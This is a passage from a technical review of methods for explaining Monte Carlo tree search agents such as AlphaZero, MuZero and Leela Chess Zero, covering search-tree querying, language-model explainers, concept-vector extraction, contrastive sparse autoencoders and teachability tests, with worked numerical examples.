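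The study shows that experts can find real errors this way, but it cannot show what share they missed, because nobody knew how many flaws the trees contained. The group deliberately ignored games the agent won, and they soon stopped looking at early decisions. The errors they found also break a rule or offend common sense, and a poor strategic judgement about a legal state would be much harder to notice. The group did not test whether these errors caused the losses, which would require correcting a prediction and rerunning the search to see whether the agent chose a different action.

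According to AIhub's *pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022), reviewers who had not built the agent varied widely in how well they did when they explored it however they liked. The researchers then gave reviewers a fixed procedure, adapted from the reviews that armies hold after a mission. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues found that reviewers who followed the procedure were more effective.

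### Answering questions about a tree

Another approach is to let people ask questions and have a program find the answers in the tree. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) does this for a planner that assigns passengers to buses. The program translates each question into computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures. AG(x) means that x holds in every state on every branch, and EF(x) means at least one branch reaches a state where x holds.

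If a dispatcher asks why a passenger was not assigned to a nearer bus, the program first checks AG(passengers on board ≤ capacity) for that bus. If the capacity is never exceeded, it checks whether the pick-up and drop-off would be on time. It then reports how often a condition fails and by how much, for example that the passenger would arrive late in 10% of cases, by an average of 23 minutes. When the search has barely explored the alternative, the dispatcher can ask the program to search further from that branch.

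In a survey, 82 people rated these explanations as easier to understand, more satisfying, more complete and more helpful for judging the planner's reliability than a map or a picture of the search tree. The survey did not test whether participants could predict the planner's choices or catch its mistakes. In the formulas, "every branch" covers only the branches that the search examined, and the 10% is a share of the states in the tree. Since MCTS visits promising branches more often than others, this share is not the probability that the passenger will be late.

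*Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) argues that an ordinary search tree contains little human-readable information, and takes more from common extensions of MCTS. One extension tracks the best and worst results still possible after each move, so it can prove that a move wins. In a position from the board game Breakthrough, the chosen move had an average score of only 0.46 (1 is a win), but the program could report much better evidence for it, a proof that the move forced a win within two turns.

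Another extension records how well a move does when it is played at any later point in the simulations. The program used these records to explain a choice in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. In the explanation, the position was described as balanced, yet 89 of the 221 available moves were described as highly likely wins. According to the explanation, the agent passed over one move with an estimated 100% chance of winning because that move's later record was slightly worse. More probably, the estimate came from only a few simulations and means very little. A template will present such an estimate with confidence unless it also accounts for the move's visit count.

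Process mining, which companies use to reconstruct how work is actually done from records of events, can summarise many decisions at once. In *Exploring Explainable Multi-agent MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining*, Qian, Miller and Zhao (2025) apply it to an agent that plays a small version of checkers. They record the agent's decisions over 100 games and use three algorithms to turn the log into diagrams of which decisions follow which. They hypothesise that these diagrams can explain why the agent chose a move and what it would do later. One measure of a diagram's quality is how much of the log it can reproduce. But a diagram could reproduce every sequence without showing why the agent preferred it, since a regular order of events does not establish a cause.

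### Language models as explainers

Language models let people ask questions in ordinary words. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the logic for the bus planner but uses language models to interpret the questions and write the answers. The models sort questions about particular decisions into 26 predefined types, each with its own examples of how to write the logic. On 620 test questions, the GPT version of the system scored 72% on an automatic measure of factual consistency, compared with 42% for GPT-4o without the system. However, experts have to rewrite the question types and formulas for each new problem.

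Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) dropped the logic in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Their system saves the whole search tree, including visits, values and the outcomes of each action. A language model, Llama 3.3, identifies which position, action or path a question is about. A separate step checks whether the tree contains enough evidence for an answer and, if not, runs more simulations from the relevant position. Llama 3.3 then writes an explanation from the retrieved statistics.

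The evaluation used 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small grid where an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The language model identified the right position in 20 cases but the right action in only 15. The step that judges whether there is enough evidence was right every time, but it uses hand-written rules and a person's help, so its accuracy doesn't measure the language model's abilities.

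The faithfulness check tested whether each answer mentioned the key evidence, such as the agent's chosen action and the risks. Of the 21 answers, 15 passed all the checks. This is a weak test, because an answer can mention the right things and still get them wrong. In the paper's printed example, the model explains why the agent moved left, but it gives the risk of moving down first as 34.1% and a few lines later as 78.4%. Moving left has a risk of 58.4%, so if the first figure were right, moving down would be safer and the explanation would make no sense. A stricter check would compare every number and every "higher" or "lower" in the answer with the saved tree. Another useful test would be to alter the tree and see whether the explanation changes accordingly.

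### When the nodes are not positions

All these methods assume that a person, or at least a program, can interpret the nodes of the tree. The nodes of MuZero's tree are hidden states, which nobody can read directly and which can drift from the real game. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) found in *Visualizing MuZero Models* that the hidden states MuZero predicts for a sequence of actions may diverge from the states it computes from observations after those actions.

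*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measures how much this matters for MuZero's predictions. The researchers trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence produced. Over short horizons, the errors were close to zero when the agent followed its own policy, but they grew with each further step. Across all possible sequences of four or eight actions, the errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to play.

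The policy normally keeps MuZero's search away from these sequences. When He and colleagues removed the policy's guidance and replaced the network's value estimates with random play inside the model, search with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. It worked to some extent in the pole task, but much worse than the same search with the true rules. This is a problem for explanation, because to say why an agent rejected a move, we have to rely on lines it would seldom play, and the model's predictions are least trustworthy for those lines.

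Researchers can make the hidden states visible by training a second network, a decoder, to turn them back into observations. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) did this for Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku and three Atari games. The decoded boards were accurate for a few imagined moves but blurry after 20. The Atari pictures deteriorated faster, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Pong.

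They also decoded part of a Gomoku search tree. Some nodes were impossible because the search had placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after one side had won, and the decoded boards for these nodes were blurred. The Tug of War agent also searched past the end of the game, which distorted its ranking of moves. But in Gomoku the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves beyond the end, so these nodes did little harm.

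In Go, averaging 15 or 30 successive value predictions gave a more accurate estimate than a single prediction, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. More simulations improved play in both board games, although thousands of simulations per move made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. The value at the root can therefore be accurate even when many nodes below it are wrong. An explanation that picks out one of these nodes as "the position the agent is aiming for" may describe a position that cannot occur.

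The decoded boards also need some caution, because Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with MuZero, which pushed the hidden states towards a form the decoder could read. The agent's play changed little, and *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* found that a similar change made the model more accurate without altering the role of planning. But neither result shows that an ordinary MuZero stores a readable board in its hidden states. A blurred picture could also be the decoder's failure, since it too had little training on impossible positions.

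### What the values leave unexplained

Even a tree made entirely of legal, readable positions would show only how the network valued each position, not which features of the position led to that value. When the Tug of War group compared the two similar futures with opposite predictions, they could see that at least one evaluation was wrong, but not what had caused the error. A deeper search does not solve the problem, because it replaces one unexplained number with an average of many. The exception is a line that reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the result.

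In the invented chess tree, a player can see why the queen capture is bad. The rook move is harder to explain, because no line below it wins anything and the network evaluates the positions at about 0.2. White may be better because of the open file, a weak pawn or an exposed king, and the tree would look the same in each case. To choose between these reasons, we need to know which property the network responds to as the line unfolds, and whether that property is missing from the rejected lines. We can take the two sets of positions to compare from the tree, but we have to find the property in the network's activations.

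## Extracting dynamic concepts from chosen and rejected lines

Schut and colleagues framed finding this property as an optimisation problem. For a given position, they take AlphaZero's chosen line and several rejected lines, and find a concept vector that scores the chosen line higher at every step. Nobody has to name the concept or label positions beforehand, so in principle the method can find ideas that chess players have no word for.

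### Choosing the positions and the lines

The method starts from positions in AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the program, judged by their policies alone, disagree about the best move. The versions differ by 75 Elo points, which means the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker one by the standard Elo formula. Where they disagree, the right move may depend on something the network learned late in training, so these positions are more likely to involve complex ideas than positions where any competent player would find the move. But the versions may also disagree because two moves are about equally good.

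Schut and colleagues then run the tree search. In the chosen line, each player always makes the move with the highest estimated value. In one example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays the queen back to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on Black's king, but they report that it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

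Comparing the chosen line with a single alternative would leave too many possible explanations, so the researchers also use rejected lines that branch off later, for instance after the first or second move of the chosen line. They expect the extra comparisons to reduce noise and make it less likely that one vector mixes several ideas.

The lines are 5 or 10 moves deep, counting both players' moves. The researchers require a chosen and a rejected line to differ by at least 0.20 in value (a tenth of the full range) or 10% in visits. This excludes pairs where the search could almost as easily have preferred the other line. Some concepts matter only to the player carrying out the plan, so for these the researchers compare every second position instead of all of them.

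The researchers also had to choose which layers to search for concepts. For each layer, they computed the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions the activations span, using 17,184 positions. At the last layer before the network divides into its policy and value outputs, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmaster games, out of a possible 16,384. At a layer in the policy part, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers took the higher ranks for AlphaZero's games as a hint that these layers might contain concepts that do not occur in human play, so they searched there.

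Greater variety in AlphaZero's positions does not obviously explain the difference, because the raw input from its games had a slightly lower rank (728 against 730). But rank counts every independent variation, including any that plays no part in choosing a move, so a higher rank is only a reason to search a layer. Late layers may also be harder to read, as Lomasov and colleagues found in the chess transformer they probed, and a method that looks for directions would miss any non-linear concepts there.

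### Finding the vector

With the activations recorded, Schut and colleagues solve this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃

Here v is the concept vector, z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at depth t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the list at the same depth of the rejected line that branches off at step j. T is the depth of the chosen line. T̃ is the last step at which the researchers look for a rejected line, and they generally set it to T − 5 so that the lines are deep enough. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in v. The researchers minimise it because this tends to make most of the weights zero, which fits their definition of a concept as a *unit* of knowledge with irrelevant information removed. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best solution rather than one that is only better than its neighbours.

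The formula as printed has a trivial solution in which every weight in v is zero. Both lines then score 0 at every depth, and the constraints hold because 0 ≥ 0. The zero vector also has the smallest possible L1 norm, so a program that followed the formula would always return it. Requiring the chosen line to score strictly higher would not help, because any vector that satisfies the constraints could be scaled down towards zero and still satisfy them.

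Schut and colleagues did obtain usable vectors, so their program must have included a further condition, which the article's main text does not give. The usual remedy in problems of this kind is a *margin*. The chosen line has to win by at least some fixed amount, such as 1:

v · z⁺ₜ − v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ ≥ 1

The margin excludes the zero vector. Its size is arbitrary, since doubling it doubles every weight in the solution and leaves the direction unchanged.

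Suppose a layer has only three activations, and we compare a chosen line with one rejected line at two depths.

| Depth | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.4) | (0.5, −0.1, 0.2) |
| 2 | (1.0, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.4, 0, −0.3) |

The dot product of v with each difference has to be at least 1. The third activation can't meet this constraint alone, because it is higher in the chosen line at depth 1 and lower at depth 2. The first activation can, with a weight of at least 1 / 0.5 = 2 at depth 1 and 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 at depth 2. A weight of 2.5 satisfies both, so the solution is v = (2.5, 0, 0). The chosen line scores 2.25 against 1.00 at depth 1, and 2.50 against 1.50 at depth 2.

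The vector (2.2, 0, −0.4) also satisfies the constraints, with differences of 1.02 and 1.00. Its L1 norm is 2.6, slightly larger than the 2.5 of (2.5, 0, 0), so we prefer (2.5, 0, 0). If we minimised ordinary length instead, we would prefer (2.2, 0, −0.4), because its length is only √(2.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 2.24. Minimising the L1 norm tends to concentrate the weight on a few activations, where minimising ordinary length would tend to spread it over several.

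Suppose we add a rejected line that follows the chosen line for one move and then departs from it. At depth 2, its activations are (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), so the difference from the chosen line is (0.1, 0.4, 0). The old vector gives a difference of only 0.25, which is too small. The new solution is (2.5, 1.875, 0), with an L1 norm of 4.375. The vector now includes the second activation because the first is nearly as high in the added line as in the chosen one and so cannot fully explain the choice.

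### Plans that prevent something

Many good moves work by stopping something from happening. Schut and colleagues call this *prophylactic planning*, after the chess term for such moves, and contrast it with *active planning*, in which the chosen line increases the presence of a concept. Their example is a plan that avoids losing a piece. For preventive plans, they reverse the inequality:

v · z⁺ₜ ≤ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ

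The vector now scores the rejected lines higher, so it should represent whatever the chosen line avoids.

Mathematically, though, this is the same problem, because if v satisfies the original constraints, −v satisfies the reversed ones and has the same L1 norm. In the first version of the example, reversing the inequality and the margin gives (−2.5, 0, 0), with scores of −2.25 for the chosen line and −1.00 for the rejected line at depth 1. The optimisation therefore can't show whether a plan promotes something or prevents its opposite, such as keeping a knight or preventing its loss.

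Schut and colleagues use activations taken after the network sets negative values to zero. If the vector depends mainly on an activation that is large in the rejected lines and close to zero in the chosen line, a natural reading is that the plan avoids what the activation represents. This is only a rule of thumb, because the network could equally have an activation that is large when the knight is safe.

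### What the constraints do and do not require

Schut and colleagues describe active planning as increasing the presence of a concept, but their constraints compare the two lines only at the same depth, not successive positions within the chosen line. If the chosen line scores 5, 4 and 3 on some vector and the rejected line scores 2, 1 and 0, all the constraints hold even though the concept becomes weaker with every move.

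A static concept can also satisfy the definition of a dynamic concept. If White wins a pawn on the first move of the chosen line and keeps it, a vector that encodes an extra pawn will score that line higher throughout, even though the vector doesn't describe anything that develops over time. Researchers who want only concepts that build up could add the constraint that the score must rise from one of the player's positions to the next.

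The requirement that the chosen line score higher at every depth also excludes many familiar concepts. Mobility fails at depth 1 when the knight retreats to the edge on its way to the centre. Material also fails when a player sacrifices a piece and wins it back later. A vector for the knight manoeuvre can pass only if it scores the position higher right after the retreat, for example because the network encodes that the knight can soon reach the centre. This is the most interesting kind of vector the method could find, because it would mean the network represents something about the future of the line.

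However, it is too easy to find a vector that works for a single position. With a depth of 10, there are about five rejected lines and at most about 50 comparisons, while the vector has up to 16,384 weights. If none of the 50 differences is a linear combination of the others, some vector satisfies every constraint with any margin we like, even if we swap the labels "chosen" and "rejected" at random. Some solution also has no more than 50 non-zero weights, so even a sparse solution is not evidence that the network has a concept.

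Evidence that a vector captures a general concept has to come from positions other than the one it was extracted from. Schut and colleagues say that many of their vectors may apply to only one position, so they filter the vectors afterwards. To test a vector on a new position, they run the search again, take a chosen and a rejected line, and check whether the vector scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every depth. If it does, the position becomes a *prototype*, an example of the concept in use.

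Some positions will pass this check by luck. A meaningless vector has about an even chance of scoring the chosen line higher at any one depth. If the results at the five depths were independent, 1 position in 32 would pass at all of them, or about 31 in 1,000. But successive positions in a line resemble each other, so a vector that scores the chosen line higher at depth 1 will probably also do so at depth 2. If the result were the same at every depth, half the positions would pass. The number of prototypes therefore means little unless we also know how many a random vector of similar sparsity would produce.

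### Linearity and one concept per plan

Like linear probing, the method assumes that networks encode concepts as directions. The results of McGrath and colleagues support this for many human concepts, but it is less clear whether plans are encoded this way. The last layer before the outputs has 256 activations for each of the 64 squares, and a concept vector has a separate weight for each activation at each square. If the layer represents a knight manoeuvre mainly at the squares involved, the same manoeuvre two files to the left uses different activations, and a sparse vector will miss it. The method can find a general plan only if the network has activations that respond the same way wherever on the board the plan takes place.

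The method also looks for a single concept to explain each plan, though Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may involve several. Suppose a chosen line differs from a rejected one in king safety for the first two steps and in material at the third. If a separate activation measures each, the differences might be (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). No vector using only one activation satisfies all three constraints, and with a margin of 1 the solution is (1, 1), which blends king safety and material even though the network represents them separately. A person looking at the positions that score highest on this vector might struggle to say what they have in common, or might invent a theme to cover them all.

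The third assumption is that one or more concepts motivate a plan, which Schut and colleagues define as a deliberate sequence of actions. But in their mathematical account, AlphaZero picks a line because each move in it has the highest estimated value. A concept can influence that choice only by affecting the moves the network proposes or the values it estimates. As with a probe, the direction may track something that merely accompanies the real reason. For example, a knight on a strong square may also block a dangerous pawn, and the network's outputs may depend only on the pawn. To test whether a concept affects the choice of move, the researchers later strengthened it in the activations.

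### Does the vector only mean "winning"?

Every chosen line has a higher value or more visits than the rejected line, and the search visits higher-value moves more often. If the network has a direction for "this player is winning", the chosen line will often score higher on it. Such a direction could satisfy the constraints in many positions without corresponding to any particular plan. Schut and colleagues do not report this *value confound*, which is an inference from how the method selects its pairs.

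A direction of this kind probably exists, because the network computes its value output from the layer the researchers examined, with only a few layers in between. McGrath and colleagues could also predict much of Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's activations with a linear probe. If the extracted vector is close to this direction, the explanation for every move becomes "it led to a better position", which anyone could already see from the search tree.

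Using both players' positions instead of only one player's can affect which directions pass. AlphaZero's value output is from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is, so when the opponent is to move, a direction for "the player to move is winning" should score the chosen line lower than the rejected one. If the researcher uses every position, that direction will fail at about half the depths, but a direction for "White is winning" would still pass, provided that the network has one. Both can pass if the researcher uses only the planning player's positions.

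There is another reason not to assume the worst. The values that rank the lines come from the search, while the concept vector is applied to the network's activations for single positions. The network's own estimate of who is winning might at first be no higher after the queen's retreat to c1 than after the natural capture, and only the search would reveal the difference. This may be common in positions where two versions of the network disagree.

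We can check whether a concept vector adds anything to the network's value output, which the program already computes. For each pair of lines, we record the value output at every depth, from the planning player's viewpoint, and count the pairs in which it is higher for the chosen line at every depth. If the concept vector satisfies the constraints in 80 out of 100 new pairs and the value output does so in 78, mostly the same ones, the vector adds little new information. If the value output satisfies them in only 40, the vector must be responding to something else in many of the others.

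A more direct test would separate plan from value by design. The researcher would collect lines with and without a particular plan that a strong player can recognise, then pair them so that the plan's presence does not predict a line's value.

| Pair of lines | A "winning" direction | A direction for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Only one has the plan, and the values are equal | No consistent difference | Higher on the line with the plan |
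| Neither has the plan, and one value is much higher | Higher on the better line | No consistent difference |
| Only one has the plan, and it has the lower value | Higher on the line without the plan | Higher on the line with the plan |

The last row is the most demanding test, because the two hypotheses predict opposite results. But a vector could fail it for a legitimate reason. The network might represent something like "this regrouping works here", and the score should then fall when the regrouping is a mistake. The first two rows would still distinguish such a concept from a general sense of who is winning, because the vector should respond to a sound plan when the value is equal, and should not respond when one player simply leaves a queen undefended.

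We could also fit a linear probe for value, remove its direction from the activations, and check whether the concept vector still separates chosen from rejected lines in new positions. If it does, the vector contains more than the value the probe detects. A failure would be harder to interpret because removing one direction can destroy other information, a risk described in Pálsson's review.

### Contrastive sparse autoencoders

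Poupart extended the idea to Leela Chess Zero with a method that does not need a separate optimisation for each plan, and that allows a plan to involve many concepts at once. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If h is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e) and ĥ = W_d f + b_d

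ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, f is the list of features, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h from those features. Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d to reduce the loss ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the L1 term penalises using many features. The learned features have no names, so a person has to look at the positions that activate each one most strongly and guess what it represents.

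Poupart's version is *contrastive* because it works on pairs. One input joins the activations for the present position, at the root of the search tree, to those for a position at depth t in the chosen line. The other joins the same root activations to those for a position at depth t in a rejected line. He divided the features into a shared group, c, and a differentiating group, d, and added a term to the loss:

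‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The plus and minus signs refer to the chosen and rejected lines, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The term with c penalises any difference between the shared features of the two inputs. The term with d penalises differentiating features that are active in both.

For example, suppose the shared features are (2, 0) for the chosen line and (1.5, 0) for the rejected one. Their difference adds 0.5 to the loss. If the differentiating features are (3, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), only the last is active in both, and it adds 1 × 1 = 1, for a total of 1.5. Training could reduce this total by making the last feature inactive for one of the lines, or by moving what it represents to the shared group.

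Two more terms give the groups their intended roles. One requires the shared features to reconstruct the activations for the root position, so that information about the present board collects there. The other trains a linear probe to tell from the differentiating features whether a position came from the chosen or the rejected line:

−log P(d⁺) − log(1 − P(d⁻))

P is the probability the probe assigns to "chosen". If the probe assigns 0.8 to the position from the chosen line and 0.4 to the one from the rejected line, the loss is 0.22 + 0.51 = 0.73. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would have a loss of 1.39.

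This design still does not guarantee that a differentiating feature concerns a plan. After several moves, two lines lead to boards that differ in many ways. A feature for a black rook on a particular file could fully satisfy the contrastive term by being active in one line and inactive in the other, even if the rook had nothing to do with the choice. Only the probe term in the loss favours features related to why the search chose one line over the other.

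The results for this part were weak. Poupart trained linear probes on the finished features and tested them on new examples:

| Features | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy, if half the examples are "chosen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 | 54% |
| Differentiating | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 | 57% |
| Both | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 | 58% |

Poupart does not report the accuracy in the last column. It is calculated from the precision and recall, assuming the two classes are equally large, as they are when the examples come in pairs. Guessing at random would then give an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 0.5. Always answering "chosen" would give an F1 of 0.667, higher than any probe's. So the differentiating features carry only a little information about which line the search preferred, although the training explicitly rewarded them for it.

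Poupart also writes that the probe performs better with the shared features than with the differentiating ones, but his table shows the opposite on all three measures. The table matches what the method was designed to do, so the sentence may be a mistake. Either way, the difference is small and doesn't show that the autoencoder separated concepts about the plan from facts about the current board.

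Other checks support the same conclusion. Poupart reports that 153 of the shared features were active less than 0.1% of the time, while 119 of the differentiating features were active more than 10% of the time. He concludes that the shared features were too specialised, with some acting almost like look-up tables for particular lines, and that the differentiating features were too general. When he grouped the test examples by either set of features, he found no clear difference in how specific the groups were to a square, a line or the search's preference.

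Poupart's probes did poorly, but their task was much harder than the one for which Schut and colleagues could find a perfect solution. The probes had to work across many positions and on examples outside their training data, whereas Schut and colleagues fitted each vector to the lines of one position, where a vector that separates chosen from rejected lines perfectly is nearly always available. Poupart's features also describe activations one square at a time, so that he can display them on the board. If his probes received a single square's features, which the paper does not make clear, those features may often have come from a part of the board that was the same in both lines. The choice of rejected lines may matter as well, and Poupart leaves open how deep the compared positions should be and how many moves the two lines may share.

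He interpreted a few hand-picked features by looking at the 16 examples that activated each most strongly. One feature seemed to concern protection. In one position it was active on the king, on a square where the king is traditionally safe, and along the path between them. Another seemed to concern threats by rooks, and was active on a square from which a rook could give check or on a knight that a rook could take.

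These descriptions are plausible, and a path to a safe square does suggest something about future moves. But a strong player could see each of them from a single board, so they could be static concepts. Comparing the same feature at the root and along both lines would help show that the features are dynamic, and Poupart recommends this for future work. One practical obstacle he mentions is that Leela's input turns the board around when Black is to move, so two similar positions produce quite different activations, and a feature may mean different things for White and Black.

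### Looking for known dynamic concepts in Go

Neither chess method has a correct answer to check its results against. When a dynamic concept is already known to people, researchers can check whether its vector responds to the right positions. *From Static to Dynamic Concept Detection in Sequential Decision-Making*, a thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, does this for Go. It trains an agent by self-play with Monte Carlo tree search, then adapts a method for detecting static concepts to compare chosen with rejected lines. The thesis reports that the network acquired known human concepts, both static and dynamic.

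This makes it more plausible that comparing lines can detect dynamic concepts, and that the method works outside chess. The value confound remains, because a known concept may also occur mostly in lines that are going well. For example, a network could appear to represent a sequence that captures a group of stones when the probe is mainly detecting that one player is ahead.

The thesis also tests whether concepts can improve training. It adds rewards for moves that use important concepts to the usual reward for the final result. When hand-written functions identified the concepts, the agent learned better than it did with the usual reward alone. Another experiment used a *joint embedding model*, a network trained to match positions and moves with concepts. This model often identified the wrong concept, so when its output was used in the reward, the agent was no longer rewarded for the right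 things.

This failure also matters for explanation. The hand-written functions check for a concept by fixed rules, while the joint embedding model has to infer it, and its errors became visible because they harmed the reward. When a concept vector is used only to explain a chess move, a similar error doesn't affect any reward. The explanation may sound just as convincing, and someone has to test the vector to find the error.

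## Testing extracted concepts on the agent, a student network and grandmasters

A concept vector that separates a chosen line from rejected ones can support three claims. The weakest is that the concept is useful, meaning that a learner who studies examples of it will choose better moves. A stronger claim is that AlphaZero's network encodes the concept, and the strongest is that AlphaZero chose the line because of it. Evidence for one claim may not support another. A coach's rule of thumb can help a student without matching anything inside AlphaZero, and the network can encode a pattern that didn't affect a particular decision.

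Schut and colleagues tested their concepts on labelled positions and on altered activations in their 2023 preprint, but the main text of their 2025 article in *PNAS* gives no results for these tests. The article concentrates on a student network, a novelty score and a study with four grandmasters.

### Recognising concepts that people have already labelled

Before looking for unnamed concepts, Schut and colleagues tried the method on familiar ones. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess website Lichess, explains that they used two sets of positions for each concept, one where it was present and one where it was absent. The concepts included the presence of certain types of piece, the components of Stockfish's evaluation, openings, and themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess puzzles sorted by strategic idea. The researchers fitted a vector to some of the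 positions and measured how often it satisfied the constraints on the others. At layer 19, the last before the network divides into its policy and value outputs, the results were:

| Type of concept | Constraints satisfied on held-out positions |
|---|---|
| Pieces | 0.99 |
| Strategic Test Suite | 0.92 |
| Stockfish's evaluation | 0.76 |

If each constraint compares a position that has the concept with one that lacks it, a random vector should satisfy about half of the constraints, so the score for Stockfish's concepts is only about halfway between chance and perfection. This fits the earlier probing work by McGrath and colleagues, which found that some of Stockfish's components, particularly those about pawns, were hard to predict from AlphaZero's activations.

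These results are good evidence that the network encodes many of the labelled concepts as directions, and that the optimisation can find them. They are much weaker evidence about the discovered concepts. A person has already made sure that the labelled positive examples have something in common, but the search for a new concept starts from the lines of a single position, where there may be nothing general to find. The article also says that the supervised static concepts served only to validate the method, so success with them does not test the comparison of whole lines of play, which matters most for plans.

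### Strengthening a concept in the network

The preprint also tests whether the network uses such concepts when it chooses a move. In this *amplification* test, the researchers strengthen a concept in the activations and check how this affects the network's answers to puzzles. In its simplest form, amplification replaces the activations z with

z′ = z + αv

where v is the concept vector and α sets the strength of the change. The concept's score rises from v · z to v · z + α‖v‖², where ‖v‖ is the ordinary length of v. Because the length of a concept vector depends on an arbitrary choice of margin, the same α can mean a small change for one vector and a large one for another. With v = (2.5, 0, 0) and α = 0.1, the first activation rises by 0.25. If the researcher had doubled the margin, v would be (5, 0, 0), and the same α would raise it by 0.5. To compare concepts fairly, we first have to scale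 their vectors to the same length.

Puzzles are useful here because they have known solutions. If strengthening the vector for a theme makes the network solve more puzzles on that theme, the vector probably affects its choice of move, since merely disrupting a strong network should make it solve fewer.

However, Schut and colleagues ran the test on labelled concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, not on the concepts they had discovered. Even complete success would therefore not show whether the discovered vectors influence AlphaZero's play. It would also provide little evidence about planning, because a network can find the first move of a solution without representing the moves that follow.

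### Teaching a student network

Schut and colleagues used a different test for the discovered concepts, *teachability*. If a concept is a unit of knowledge, it should help someone solve a task, so they tested whether a weaker network could learn from the concept's prototypes.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. This gave them a player that already understood chess but did not yet know the concept. For each concept, they took the latest version whose preferred move matched the final network's in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They then divided the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and trained the student to reduce

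loss = Σ KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x))

The sum runs over the training positions x, and πₜ and πₛ are the move probabilities of the teacher and the student. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. To calculate it, we multiply each of the teacher's probabilities by the logarithm of its ratio to the student's probability for the same move, and add up the results.

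Suppose the teacher gives three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(3.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.333) ≈ 0.58. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.09. The student and teacher now also give the highest probability to the same move, and the researchers counted how often this happened on the test positions.

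Training on any positions from a stronger player's games might help a student, so other students were trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. The students trained on prototypes improved more. After 50 passes through a small training set, they matched the teacher as often as versions of AlphaZero with between 10,000 and 250,000 further steps of self-play training. The test positions were new to the students, so they could not have succeeded by memorising the answers.

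This shows that the prototypes are good teaching material. It is less clear that the students learned a specific concept, because those who trained on prototypes also improved more on *random* positions than those who had trained on random positions. The following invented figures show why this matters:

| Training positions | Gain on the concept's positions | Gain on random positions |
|---|---|---|
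| Prototypes | 30 points | 25 points |
| Random positions | 10 points | 10 points |

Prototypes have a 20-point advantage on the concept's own positions and a 15-point advantage on positions unrelated to it, so only 5 points would be specific to the concept. One possible reason for the general advantage is that the filter selects positions with a clear best move, which are better for training whatever their theme. A fairer comparison would train one student on the prototypes of one concept and a second student on those of another, then test both students on both concepts.

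The concept vector selects the positions, but the student sees only those positions and the teacher's move probabilities. A coach could pick 50 positions with a common theme by hand, and a student might learn just as much from them, even if AlphaZero's network had no direction for that theme. The student is also trained to find only the right first move, which it can learn without learning a plan, by recognising a type of position and associating a type of move with it.

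Schut and colleagues report that 97.6% of the concepts failed the teachability test, and they connect this figure to the 20% rule for choosing the student. The figure does not distinguish vectors that taught the student nothing from vectors for which the rule left no suitable student, so it does not show that almost all the vectors were meaningless. They could still have been, which would fit how easily a vector can satisfy the constraints for one position.

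### Does AlphaZero know something that people do not?

The researchers wanted concepts that were both useful and new to people. Part of their evidence that the concepts were new is the difference in rank that led them to search layers 19 and 23. Rank is the number of independent directions that a set of games spans, and the researchers informally describe it as a proxy for the number of concepts. At layer 19, the rank is about 5% higher for AlphaZero's games than for grandmaster games. They found no difference at layer 20, where both kinds of game had the maximum rank of 64, and a smaller difference at layer 21, where the rank was 88 for AlphaZero's games and 86 for grandmaster games.

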